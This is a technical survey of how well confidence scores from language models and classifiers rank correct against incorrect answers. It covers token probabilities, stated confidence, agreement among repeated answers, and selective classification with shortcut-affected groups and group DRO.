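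score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

The paper also covers the minimum token probability, which treats an answer as only as reliable as its least likely token.

The geometric mean gives every token the same weight, including tokens that have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Suppose a model answers with a single word of probability 0.4 and wraps it in nine formatting tokens (brackets, quotation marks, a label) with probabilities close to 1. The score is 0.4^(1/10), or 0.91. If every answer is one word in the same wrapping, the ranking of the answers doesn't change. But a bare one-word answer with a probability of 0.6 would score 0.6 and rank below the wrapped one, which is less likely to be right, judging by the two words' probabilities. An ordinary average of the ten probabilities is even higher, at 0.94, and *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) warns that such averages can be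 overconfident.

One remedy is to count only the tokens of the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds the answer within the generated text and uses only that part, and *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) separates the final answer to a mathematics problem from the reasoning before it. This works less well for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first, because those steps may make the answer's tokens almost certain even when the reasoning is unsound.

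Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3, an open-weight model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six confidence scores. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the weight on the answer-token probability was positive with reasoning off and negative with it on. This suggests that users can't assume the score works the same way in both modes. The negative weight doesn't prove that the score would rank answers backwards by itself, because the other five scores overlap with it.

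Token probabilities often aren't available. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of decisions by robots, ran Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B with and without reasoning. Of the six combinations, only Gemma 4 without reasoning returned usable probabilities.

### What the perplexity theorem proves

Averaging over many tokens can also hide a mistake. Perplexity, a standard measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, is one divided by the geometric mean above. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about perplexity for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones.

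Suppose the model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. The log-perplexity of each copy is then at most −log(1 − γ). The theorem states that for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large length, there is another string that the model copies wrongly, even though the log-perplexity of its correct copy is below −log(1 − γ) + ε.

The proof relies on an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues, which implies that some small changes to a very long input barely affect the model's output probabilities. For example, a model that confidently copies 1,000 0s may also write 1,000 0s when given 999 0s followed by a 1. If it gave the final 1 a probability of only 0.01, that token would add just 4.6 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0046, to the log-perplexity of the correct copy. The wrong copy has nearly the same token probabilities as the correct copy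 of 1,000 0s, so their log-perplexities are nearly equal.

Veličković and colleagues observed this pattern in a small network trained to copy and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B. The theorem applies to decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most language models, that use common position encodings and always output the most likely token. If such a model can copy the first string at every length, the theorem guarantees that confident errors exist, but it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use.

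### Asking the model for a number

Stated confidence can be collected without access to token probabilities, by prompting the model for an answer and a confidence score, usually from 0 to 100. Its main weakness for ranking answers is that models use very few of the available numbers.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent confidence values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. GPT-5.2 most often stated a confidence of 95, and 85% of those answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions, and 79% of those answers were right.

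A user who wanted the most confident 10% of Gemini's answers would have to choose at random from the 68% that share the top score. Those answers seem to have been hardly more accurate than the rest, since the model's overall accuracy was 78%. This conflicts with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for the same model. So many answers share the top score, and so many of those are wrong, that AUROC couldn't exceed about 0.57 if the three datasets were pooled. Calculating AUROC for each dataset and averaging the results may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

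Models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a coarser scale. Dai and Wang measured this separation relative to how well the model did the task, and every model scored higher with a scale from 0 to 20 than with one from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. When the scale started at 60 instead of 0, the models' numbers still clustered near the top.

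Stated confidence can bunch at the top of the scale even more in small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROC values between 0.527 and 0.683, which depended entirely on the 3% to 13% of responses below the maximum. Such scores can flag a few doubtful answers but can't pick out the best ones, because the rest all share the top score.

Tied confidence scores also make evaluations unreliable. Some software draws straight lines between the few points of the risk-coverage curve that a user can reach. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) shows that this makes scores with many ties look too good. An early version of the test in *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) split each model's answers into high and low confidence at the median. That version passed 31 of 33 models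 when ties at the median counted as high, and failed 28 of them when ties counted as low.

### Agreement, and the same mistake repeated

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. The third score is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. If 40 out of 50 answers are the same, the score is 0.8. The idea is that when a model has no firm basis for its answer, its answers will vary more.

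Agreement among repeated answers is often a good predictor of correctness. When Althoubi generated eight answers per problem, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 for Qwen3 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 0.81 to 0.89 on four other benchmarks.

Comparing repeated answers doesn't reveal an error when the model makes the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further answers all have the same meaning as the original. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors can therefore make up a larger share of all errors as models grow.

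Tan and colleagues then tested how well several scores separate each kind of error from correct answers. One score, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.76 | 0.63 |
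| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. If all the answers to a question have the same meaning, a wrong answer gets the best possible score, and a correct answer can at most tie with it. The drop for token probability is more informative because the definition doesn't require it.

A different model may help, since self-consistent errors often differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

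Much larger models also repeat their errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that 53 people on a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and was wrong in 36% of those. The larger model was more consistent but no more accurate overall, so its agreement was a weaker sign that an answer was correct.

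The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions and again found higher agreement from GPT-4.1 at equal accuracy. A small check on three Claude models found similar overconfidence. The two smaller Claude models' wrong answers also matched those of the GPT models more often than chance would predict, so agreement between different companies' models isn't fully independent evidence either.

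### What reasoning does to repeated errors

Althoubi tested the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same Qwen3 models, at two sizes and on five benchmarks. Comparing reasoning models with other models rarely isolates this effect, because the models also differ in size and training. For all ten combinations of model size and benchmark, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

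This makes the remaining errors harder to catch by agreement, but there are fewer of them. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement had a slightly lower AUROC with reasoning on, 0.92 rather than 0.95 for the smaller model on MATH-500. Users would still usually prefer reasoning on, because the gain in accuracy is much larger than the loss in ranking.

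Althoubi also tried giving more confident answers more weight in the vote. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time, so even a confidence score with a good AUROC could rarely improve the outcome.

### Thirty-three models on the same questions

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions, divided equally among six subject groups. Each model chose one of four options and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

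Lucky guesses limit how well any score can do on multiple-choice questions, but they don't explain Gemma's result. Althoubi derived the limit for a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows a share K = (a − c) / (1 − c) of the answers. No score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the highest possible AUROC is

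½ × (1 + K/a)

Gemma 3 1B was right 38.8% of the time, which gives a limit of about 0.74. Its stated confidence did no better than chance, far below that limit. For a model with 95% accuracy the limit is 0.99, so guessing can't explain why the strongest models score only about 0.8.

The table gives the average AUROC in each subject group, along with the results for two of the models.

| Subject group | Average of 33 models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
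|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 0.847 | 0.889 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 0.818 | 0.619 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 0.873 | 0.754 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 0.704 | 0.623 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 0.758 | 0.485 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 0.743 | 0.573 |

Ranking answers by confidence worked best in applied subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, even though average accuracy was lowest there, at 83%. Accuracy was highest in the humanities, at 92%. Cacioli suggests that a model has either learned a professional fact or hasn't, whereas formal reasoning can go wrong after several plausible steps, but the study doesn't test this. The order of the middle subject groups could be due to chance.

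Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but its results differed greatly between applied subjects and natural science, where its confidence was no better than chance. Cacioli argues that sampling noise can't explain the difference, because the 95% intervals for the two groups are far apart. That conclusion may be too strong, since Gemini had the widest spread of all 33 models and its run covered only 981 questions. Its interval for natural science, 0.470 to 0.497, is also suspiciously narrow. An AUROC of 0.485 would result if all the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones had the top confidence. Resampling those answers would never produce a wrong answer with lower confidence, so the interval would understate the uncertainty.

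Cacioli cautions against relying on the profile of any single model. When the questions were split at random into two halves, a model's six results in one half had a median correlation of only 0.16 with its results in the other. Overall AUROC was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 across models. The profiles are unstable because they rest on too few errors, with half of the 198 combinations of model and subject group having 20 or fewer. The atlas can therefore help someone choose between models, but not decide which subjects to trust a particular model on.

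Results also depend on how the question is asked. Twenty of the models also took a test in which they could keep or withdraw each answer, and their AUROC on it did not correlate with their AUROC in the atlas. A software fault had an even larger effect on the result for GPT-oss-120B. The first version of the atlas reported an AUROC of 0.530 for this model because a program had entered 50 for the 980 of 1,500 responses in which it found no stated confidence. Without those entries, the AUROC was 0.800.

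### Doubting errors or no longer making them

AUROC can improve between two versions of a model because the newer version states lower confidence on the errors it still makes, or because it no longer makes many of the confident errors that lowered the older version's AUROC. To tell which had happened, Cacioli checked how the newer version answered the questions that the older one had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70.

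| Older and newer model | AUROC | Confident errors by older model | Now correct | Change in confidence where still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 321 | 83% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 0.798 to 0.792 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 |

Gemma improved mainly by making fewer errors. It was nearly as confident as before in the errors that remained, and its average confidence was 91 on 32 questions that it had not got wrong before. A user would see fewer mistakes, but many of them would still pass a confidence threshold.

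Cacioli describes the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 as better monitoring, meaning the model became less confident about its errors. The comparison selects questions on which the older model was very confident, so some fall in confidence might occur by chance. The step from Opus 4.5 to 4.7 shows no such fall, so chance is probably not the main cause. However, Opus 4.5's confidence also fell by almost the same amount, from 85.7 to 77.9, on the questions it now got right. It seems to have become more cautious about difficult questions, which improves their ranking against easy questions but doesn't separate right from wrong answers among the difficult ones.

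### Predicting success on open problems

A model can also estimate its chance of success before it has an answer. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model assigned each conjecture a probability and then spent almost three weeks working on them.

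The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because they were already solved or their statements were unclear or incomplete. On the remaining 87, the mean stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, a success rate of 0.103. AUROC was still 0.714, so a solved problem usually had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
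|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The top band contained one problem, with a stated probability of 0.90, and the model failed to solve it. It had reduced the problem to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. One failure is very weak evidence about the success rate at that level, but the study offers no support for trusting the model's most confident prediction.

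With nine successes, the AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.1 even if the problems were independent. They weren't, because one argument settled two of the conjectures and another settled three. The model also chose the problems itself and left out any that it rated below 0.50, so the study can't show how it would rank problems brought by a mathematician. The ranking was still useful for deciding where to spend computing time, since the 17 problems with a probability of at least 0.75 had a success rate of 24%, compared with 7% for the rest.

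### Commitment and correctness

A model's stated confidence may partly reflect its commitment to an answer rather than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer a question and state their confidence. In a separate step, Kumaran showed each model its answer again and asked it to choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The first step didn't mention this choice.

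Kumaran then calculated two AUROC values for the same confidence scores, one for predicting correctness and one for predicting the later decision. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format, the AUROC for the decision was 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities showed no such difference. In models without reasoning, they also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROC values of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

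The difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence contains anything unrelated to correctness. If a model withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below some threshold, confidence would predict that decision perfectly even if it were only an imperfect estimate of correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

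Measurements of Gemma 4 31B's internal activity supported the same conclusion. Immediately after the model answered, and before any mention of withholding the answer, a simple classifier could use this activity to predict whether the model would later withhold it, with an AUROC of 0.94. The classifier's best AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was about 0.66.

The argument depends on token probabilities capturing most of what the model's outputs reveal about correctness. This is less plausible for reasoning models, where stated confidence ranked correctness better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons. The gap between decision and correctness was about as large in those models, but its meaning is less clear. Stated confidence still has some use in either case, because the decisions were somewhat informative, with all the models withholding wrong answers more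 often than right ones. The danger for selective prediction is a wrong answer that the model is ready to give, since it is likely to have a high score.

Developers can also train a model to rank its answers. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) reward correct answers and penalise wrong ones more heavily the higher their stated confidence ranks, using the same weights that AURC gives to errors. They report that this produced better risk-coverage curves than training for accuracy or calibration, including on tasks outside the training data.

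### Measurements on recent models

Stated confidence can still be uninformative in very capable models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave AI agents from six companies 41 financial questions and a folder of documents to search. Their accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 89.4% when the folder held only relevant documents, and from 67.5% to 80.5% when it also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. In Sánchez's chart-reading test, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average confidence of about 98, but GPT-5.6-sol was wrong on 3% of questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16%. Because the same stated confidence can go with very different error rates, ranking the two models' answers together by confidence would be risky.

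Other models vary their stated confidence more usefully. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who had been in a particular place could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Five models did worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367. Opus used the whole confidence scale, and its accuracy rose with its confidence. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

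The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wasn't the best calibrated. But its Brier score equals Opus's to three decimal places, so this comparison shows little. The Flash-Lite result is much stronger evidence that a recent model can have very poor confidence scores.

*Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) covers some of the newest models on an unusually hard task, naming the author of an anonymous text. Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident, naming the right person 27% of the time with a mean stated confidence of 17.5%. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more, compared with 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, 3.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right only 5% of the time, but its mean confidence was 43%.

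These percentages are shares of all answers, as in generalised risk. A model that rarely states confidence of 80% or more will therefore have a low percentage even if half of its confident answers are wrong.

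## Groups on which the model is confidently wrong

A confidence score that ranks a model's predictions well overall can still tend to be higher for wrong predictions than for right ones within one group of inputs, even when the test data closely match the training data. A common cause is a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't make it right.

For example, doctors often treat pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, with a chest drain. Many X-rays that show an effusion therefore also show a drain, and a model can learn to look for the drain. It will then do badly on patients who have an effusion but no drain yet. The Stanford AI Lab calls these untreated patients the most clinically relevant group.

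### How a shortcut makes errors confident

Suppose that half of the training X-rays show an effusion, and that a drain is present in 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Based on the drain alone, a model should put the odds of an effusion at 9 to 1 for a patient with a drain and 1 to 9 for a patient without one. The model should then multiply these odds by a factor that depends on how the lungs look, which is above 1 if they suggest an effusion. The table shows three patients with an effusion but no drain.

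| Factor from the lungs | Odds of effusion | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (effusion barely visible) | 0.5 to 9 | No effusion (wrong) | 95% |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | No effusion (wrong) | 75% |
| 12 (effusion fairly clear) | 12 to 9 | Effusion (right) | 57% |

The model is most confident when it is wrong, because the appearance of the lungs and the absence of a drain both point to the wrong answer. When it is right, these cues conflict, so its confidence is low. To be 95% confident in the right answer, it would need evidence favoring that answer by a factor of 162.

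The probabilities in this example are correct for patients without drains as a whole. The order reverses only among those who have an effusion, and nobody can identify them before the diagnosis. Even multicalibration wouldn't prevent this, because its groups depend on the input and the stated probability, not on the true answer.

Confident errors are also hard to find by checking a model's uncertain predictions. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier that has a straight boundary between two classes. A shortcut tilts the boundary, leaving a large region where the classifier is confident but wrong. Active learning asks people to label the inputs the model is least sure about, so it never requests labels for that region.

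### Experiments on five datasets

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary classifiers on five datasets with known shortcuts. They formed a group for each combination of the correct label and the shortcut feature, which gave six groups for MultiNLI and four for each of the other datasets. They did not give the models the group labels.

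| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Smallest group in training | Worst group's accuracy as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person blond? | Gender | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land behind the bird | Waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion? | Support device, such as a drain | Effusion without a device: 5,467 of 112,100 | Mixed |
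| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Toxic with a mention: 2,446 of 269,038 | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words, such as "never" | Follows, with negation: 1,521 of 206,175 | Rises slowly |

The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers every time. It tended to be the smallest group, except on MultiNLI, where it was sentence pairs that contain negation words and are labeled "neither".

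Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer inputs. But on CelebA, accuracy for the worst group started below 50% and kept falling, so within that group higher confidence meant a greater chance of error. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. According to the Stanford AI Lab, it never gained more than 10 percentage points until the models answered so few inputs that the estimates became noisy.

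On MultiNLI, every group's accuracy improved as coverage fell from 100% to 50%. The worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

These results show that a model's most confident predictions within a group may not have the lowest error, but not how often this happens in practice. Jones and colleagues chose datasets in which earlier work had found shortcuts, and two of the datasets are partly artificial. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and CheXpert-device consists of X-rays selected so that the presence of a device matches the diagnosis 90% of the time.

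Changing the confidence score didn't help much. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar but slightly worse curves. Disagreement between separately trained networks may reveal some shortcuts that a single network's confidence does not. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) trained ensembles of three networks on coloured digits, where the colour perfectly predicted the digit in training. The networks were fully confident on nearly every test image but disagreed with each other. They disagreed less when the shortcut was a patch in the image instead of a colour.

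### Comparison with even abstention

The worst group has the most errors to remove, so one might expect it to gain the most from abstention. To test this, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a "group-agnostic reference". At every threshold, the reference keeps as many right and wrong predictions as the real model, but draws them at random from all the right and all the wrong predictions. Every group therefore keeps the same share of its right predictions and the same share of its wrong ones. If a group's accuracy at full coverage is a, and the threshold keeps a share R of all right predictions and a share W of all wrong ones, then

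reference accuracy for the group = aR / (aR + (1 − a)W)

For example, if a group starts at 60% accuracy and the threshold keeps 80% of correct predictions and 40% of wrong ones, the group should reach 75%. On all five datasets, the worst group's actual accuracy was substantially below the reference accuracy calculated this way. The threshold kept too many of that group's errors, too few of its correct predictions, or both.

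Nobody could use the reference as a method, because it requires knowing which predictions are right. It is also a modest standard, because it only requires abstaining in the same way for every group.

### Two groups with different margins

The margin of a prediction is its confidence score, made negative if the prediction is wrong. At a threshold τ, the model is right on inputs with a margin of at least τ, wrong on those with a margin of −τ or lower, and abstains on the rest. The distribution of margins therefore determines the whole risk-coverage curve.

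For two-class tasks, Jones and colleagues measure confidence as half the natural logarithm of the odds the model assigns to its prediction. This measure is 0 for a probability of 50%, 1 for 88% and 2 for 98%.

Suppose 90% of inputs belong to a majority whose margins are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The other 10% belong to a minority whose margins have mean −0.5 and the same standard deviation.

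| | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, all inputs | 100% | 79.6% | 45.7% |
| Coverage, minority | 100% | 37.5% | 7.3% |
| Accuracy, all inputs | 91.0% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| Accuracy, minority | 30.9% | 17.8% | 8.5% |
| Reference accuracy, minority | 30.9% | 51.1% | 74.7% |
| Minority's share of all errors | 77% | 96% | 99.6% |

Nearly all the remaining errors fall on the minority, and at the strictest threshold the model is wrong on 91.5% of the minority inputs it answers. The confidence score looks very good in the overall figures partly because the model abstains on most of the minority, whose share of the answered inputs drops from 10% to 1.6%.

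Accuracy rises with confidence in the majority and falls in the minority because the two groups' mean margins have opposite signs. If margins are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation 1, the odds that a prediction with confidence t is right are e^(2mt). For the majority, m = 2, so the odds are e^(4t), which rises steeply with t. For the minority, m = −0.5, so the odds are e^(−t). A minority prediction with confidence 1 is right 27% of the time, and one with confidence 2 is right 12% of the time.

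### When a stricter threshold must help or harm

Jones and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for a wide class of symmetric margin distributions. When the distribution is "left-log-concave", raising the threshold never lowers accuracy that starts at one half or more, and never raises accuracy that starts below one half.

F(x) is the share of predictions with a margin of at most x, and f(x) is the density at x. A distribution is left-log-concave if log F is concave everywhere up to the mean, or equivalently, if f/F never increases as x increases up to the mean.

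The ratio f/F gives the proportional rate at which raising the threshold removes errors. At threshold τ, errors among the answered predictions make up a share F(−τ) of all predictions, and raising τ slightly removes them at a rate of f(−τ)/F(−τ). It removes correct predictions at a rate of f(τ)/(1 − F(τ)). Because the distribution is symmetric around its mean μ, this second rate equals f(2μ − τ)/F(2μ − τ), so both rates are values of f/F at different points.

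If more than half the predictions are right, μ is positive and −τ is further left than 2μ − τ. The ratio is then at least as large at −τ, so errors disappear at least as fast as right predictions and accuracy can't fall. If μ is negative, the positions swap and accuracy can't rise. (The proof needs an extra step for small thresholds, where one of the points is to the right of the mean.)

Normal and uniform distributions meet the condition, and so does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread. Distributions with heavy tails may not. If margins follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, centred on 2, accuracy rises from 91% at threshold 0 to 94% at threshold 1, but drops to 83% at threshold 5 and 69% at threshold 10, where the model answers only 1.1% of inputs. Accuracy falls at high thresholds because large negative margins become more common relative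 to large positive ones.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves a related result for a score that equals an item's true quality plus random noise. Expected quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality, if and only if the noise has a log-concave density.

Real margin distributions are often skewed. Jones and colleagues show that skewing a symmetric distribution to the right preserves a rising accuracy curve, and skewing it to the left preserves a falling one. Their theorem doesn't cover skew that works against the starting accuracy, as in the worst groups on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. These groups started above 50% accuracy but had a long tail of confident errors. In both groups, accuracy rose at first and then fell.

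A group can improve with a stricter threshold and still do worse than the reference. When all groups start above 50% accuracy, the worst group can match the reference only if the first abstentions remove at least as large a share of its errors as of the other groups' errors. If the worst group is wrong four times as often as the others, it needs at least four times their density of predictions near zero confidence. Simulations with normal distributions met this condition in only a few cases, mainly when the worst group's margins varied less than the others'. If the groups' distributions are log-concave and differ only by a shift, as in the two-group example, the worst group can never beat the reference.

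### A new test with vision-language models

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, repeated the Waterbirds test with three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. They used the models without further training and took the gap between the two largest class logits as the confidence score. They described the classes in two ways, either with the names of 200 bird species, grouped into waterbirds and landbirds, or with just the words "waterbird" and "landbird". The table shows the worst group's error rate.

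| Model and descriptions | 90% target coverage | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, species | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP, species | 30.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| SigLIP, species | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP, two words | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP, two words | 73.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP, two words | 51.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% |

Consistent with the theorem, the error rate fell as the model answered less where it was below one half at 90% coverage, and rose where it was above one half. Both halves of the table used the same images and networks, so changing the descriptions alone reversed the effect of abstaining. In five of the six cases, the worst group's error rate at 80% coverage was clearly above the group-agnostic reference.

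However, starting accuracy doesn't determine whether a group's error rises or falls for every confidence score. When Sahoo and colleagues ranked the same two-word predictions by the largest logit alone, the worst group's error rate fell slightly for all three models. For OpenAI CLIP, it fell from 52.5% at 90% coverage to 50.4% at 70%. Changing the score changes the margin distribution for the same predictions, and the new distribution need not be symmetric.

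They also tested the shortcut directly by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. With the species descriptions, moving a bird between land and water changed OpenAI CLIP's confidence 1.67 times as much, on average, as moving it to another background of the same type. The ratio was 1.56 for LAION CLIP and 1.39 for SigLIP. Pasting artefacts could account for part of this.

The effect didn't carry over to NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass, rock and dim light. When the score was the gap between logits, error in the worst setting fell steeply as coverage decreased, and was not clearly above the reference. Switching to the largest logit raised that setting's error by 5 to 7 points at 80% coverage, so a score that helps the worst group on one dataset can harm it on another.

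### Training for the worst group

Because starting accuracy matters so much, Jones and colleagues tried to equalise it across groups with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It requires a group label for every training example, but the trained model can be used without them.

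Training this way brought the groups' accuracies much closer together. It also made their margin distributions more similar, although the method isn't designed to do that. The worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell, about as fast as the reference, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

In two MultiNLI groups, accuracy still dropped at very low coverage. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples from these groups and found that 17 were mislabeled. Many of the apparent confident errors were therefore probably correct predictions.

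The new objective may not account for all of the improvement, because the group DRO models on the three image datasets also had much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorisation. On Waterbirds it was 10,000 times as strong as in ordinary training. By memorising a small group, a network can fit it perfectly in training without learning anything that transfers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that models often had perfect training accuracy on minority groups but did poorly on the same groups in new data. When this happens, every group's training loss is already close to zero, so group DRO has little left to correct.

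*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) reports a case where group DRO made abstention worse. A small language model learned to detect toxic comments in the collection that CivilComments comes from. With ordinary training, the overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75% as coverage decreased to 70%. With group DRO, the error rate rose as coverage decreased.

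Surana attributes the rise to group DRO's high calibration error, but calibration error alone doesn't show that the order is wrong. A more likely cause is that the training didn't work as intended. Comments that mentioned no identity group kept 83% of the weight, although the model already made few errors on them. The result is therefore weak evidence against group DRO in general, but it shows that using the method doesn't guarantee a good order.

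Group DRO and giving rare groups more weight also created new confident errors. The ordinary model never assigned a toxicity probability above 0.99 to harmless comments that mentioned white people, Muslims, or gay and lesbian people. The models trained with these two methods did so for 1.5% to 4.3% of those comments, including one that condemned Nazis.

Ordinary training also left a large error gap for one group in Surana's experiment. The error rate for comments mentioning women exceeded the rate for comments mentioning no identity group by 3.6 points at 100% coverage, but by only 0.1 points at 70%. For comments mentioning white people, the gap shrank only from 19.9 points to 11.4. The test set contained just 276 comments mentioning white people, but the difference is large.

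### Repairs that use less group information

Labeling groups takes a lot of work, and someone has to know about the shortcut first. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for the affected training examples without group labels. A trained network classifies most examples by a shared rule but fits the exceptions one by one, so its predictions for the exceptions change more easily when the input is perturbed. Kumar applies a fixed perturbation to every training input, treats those whose prediction flips as likely exceptions, and rebalances the training data. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true group labels.

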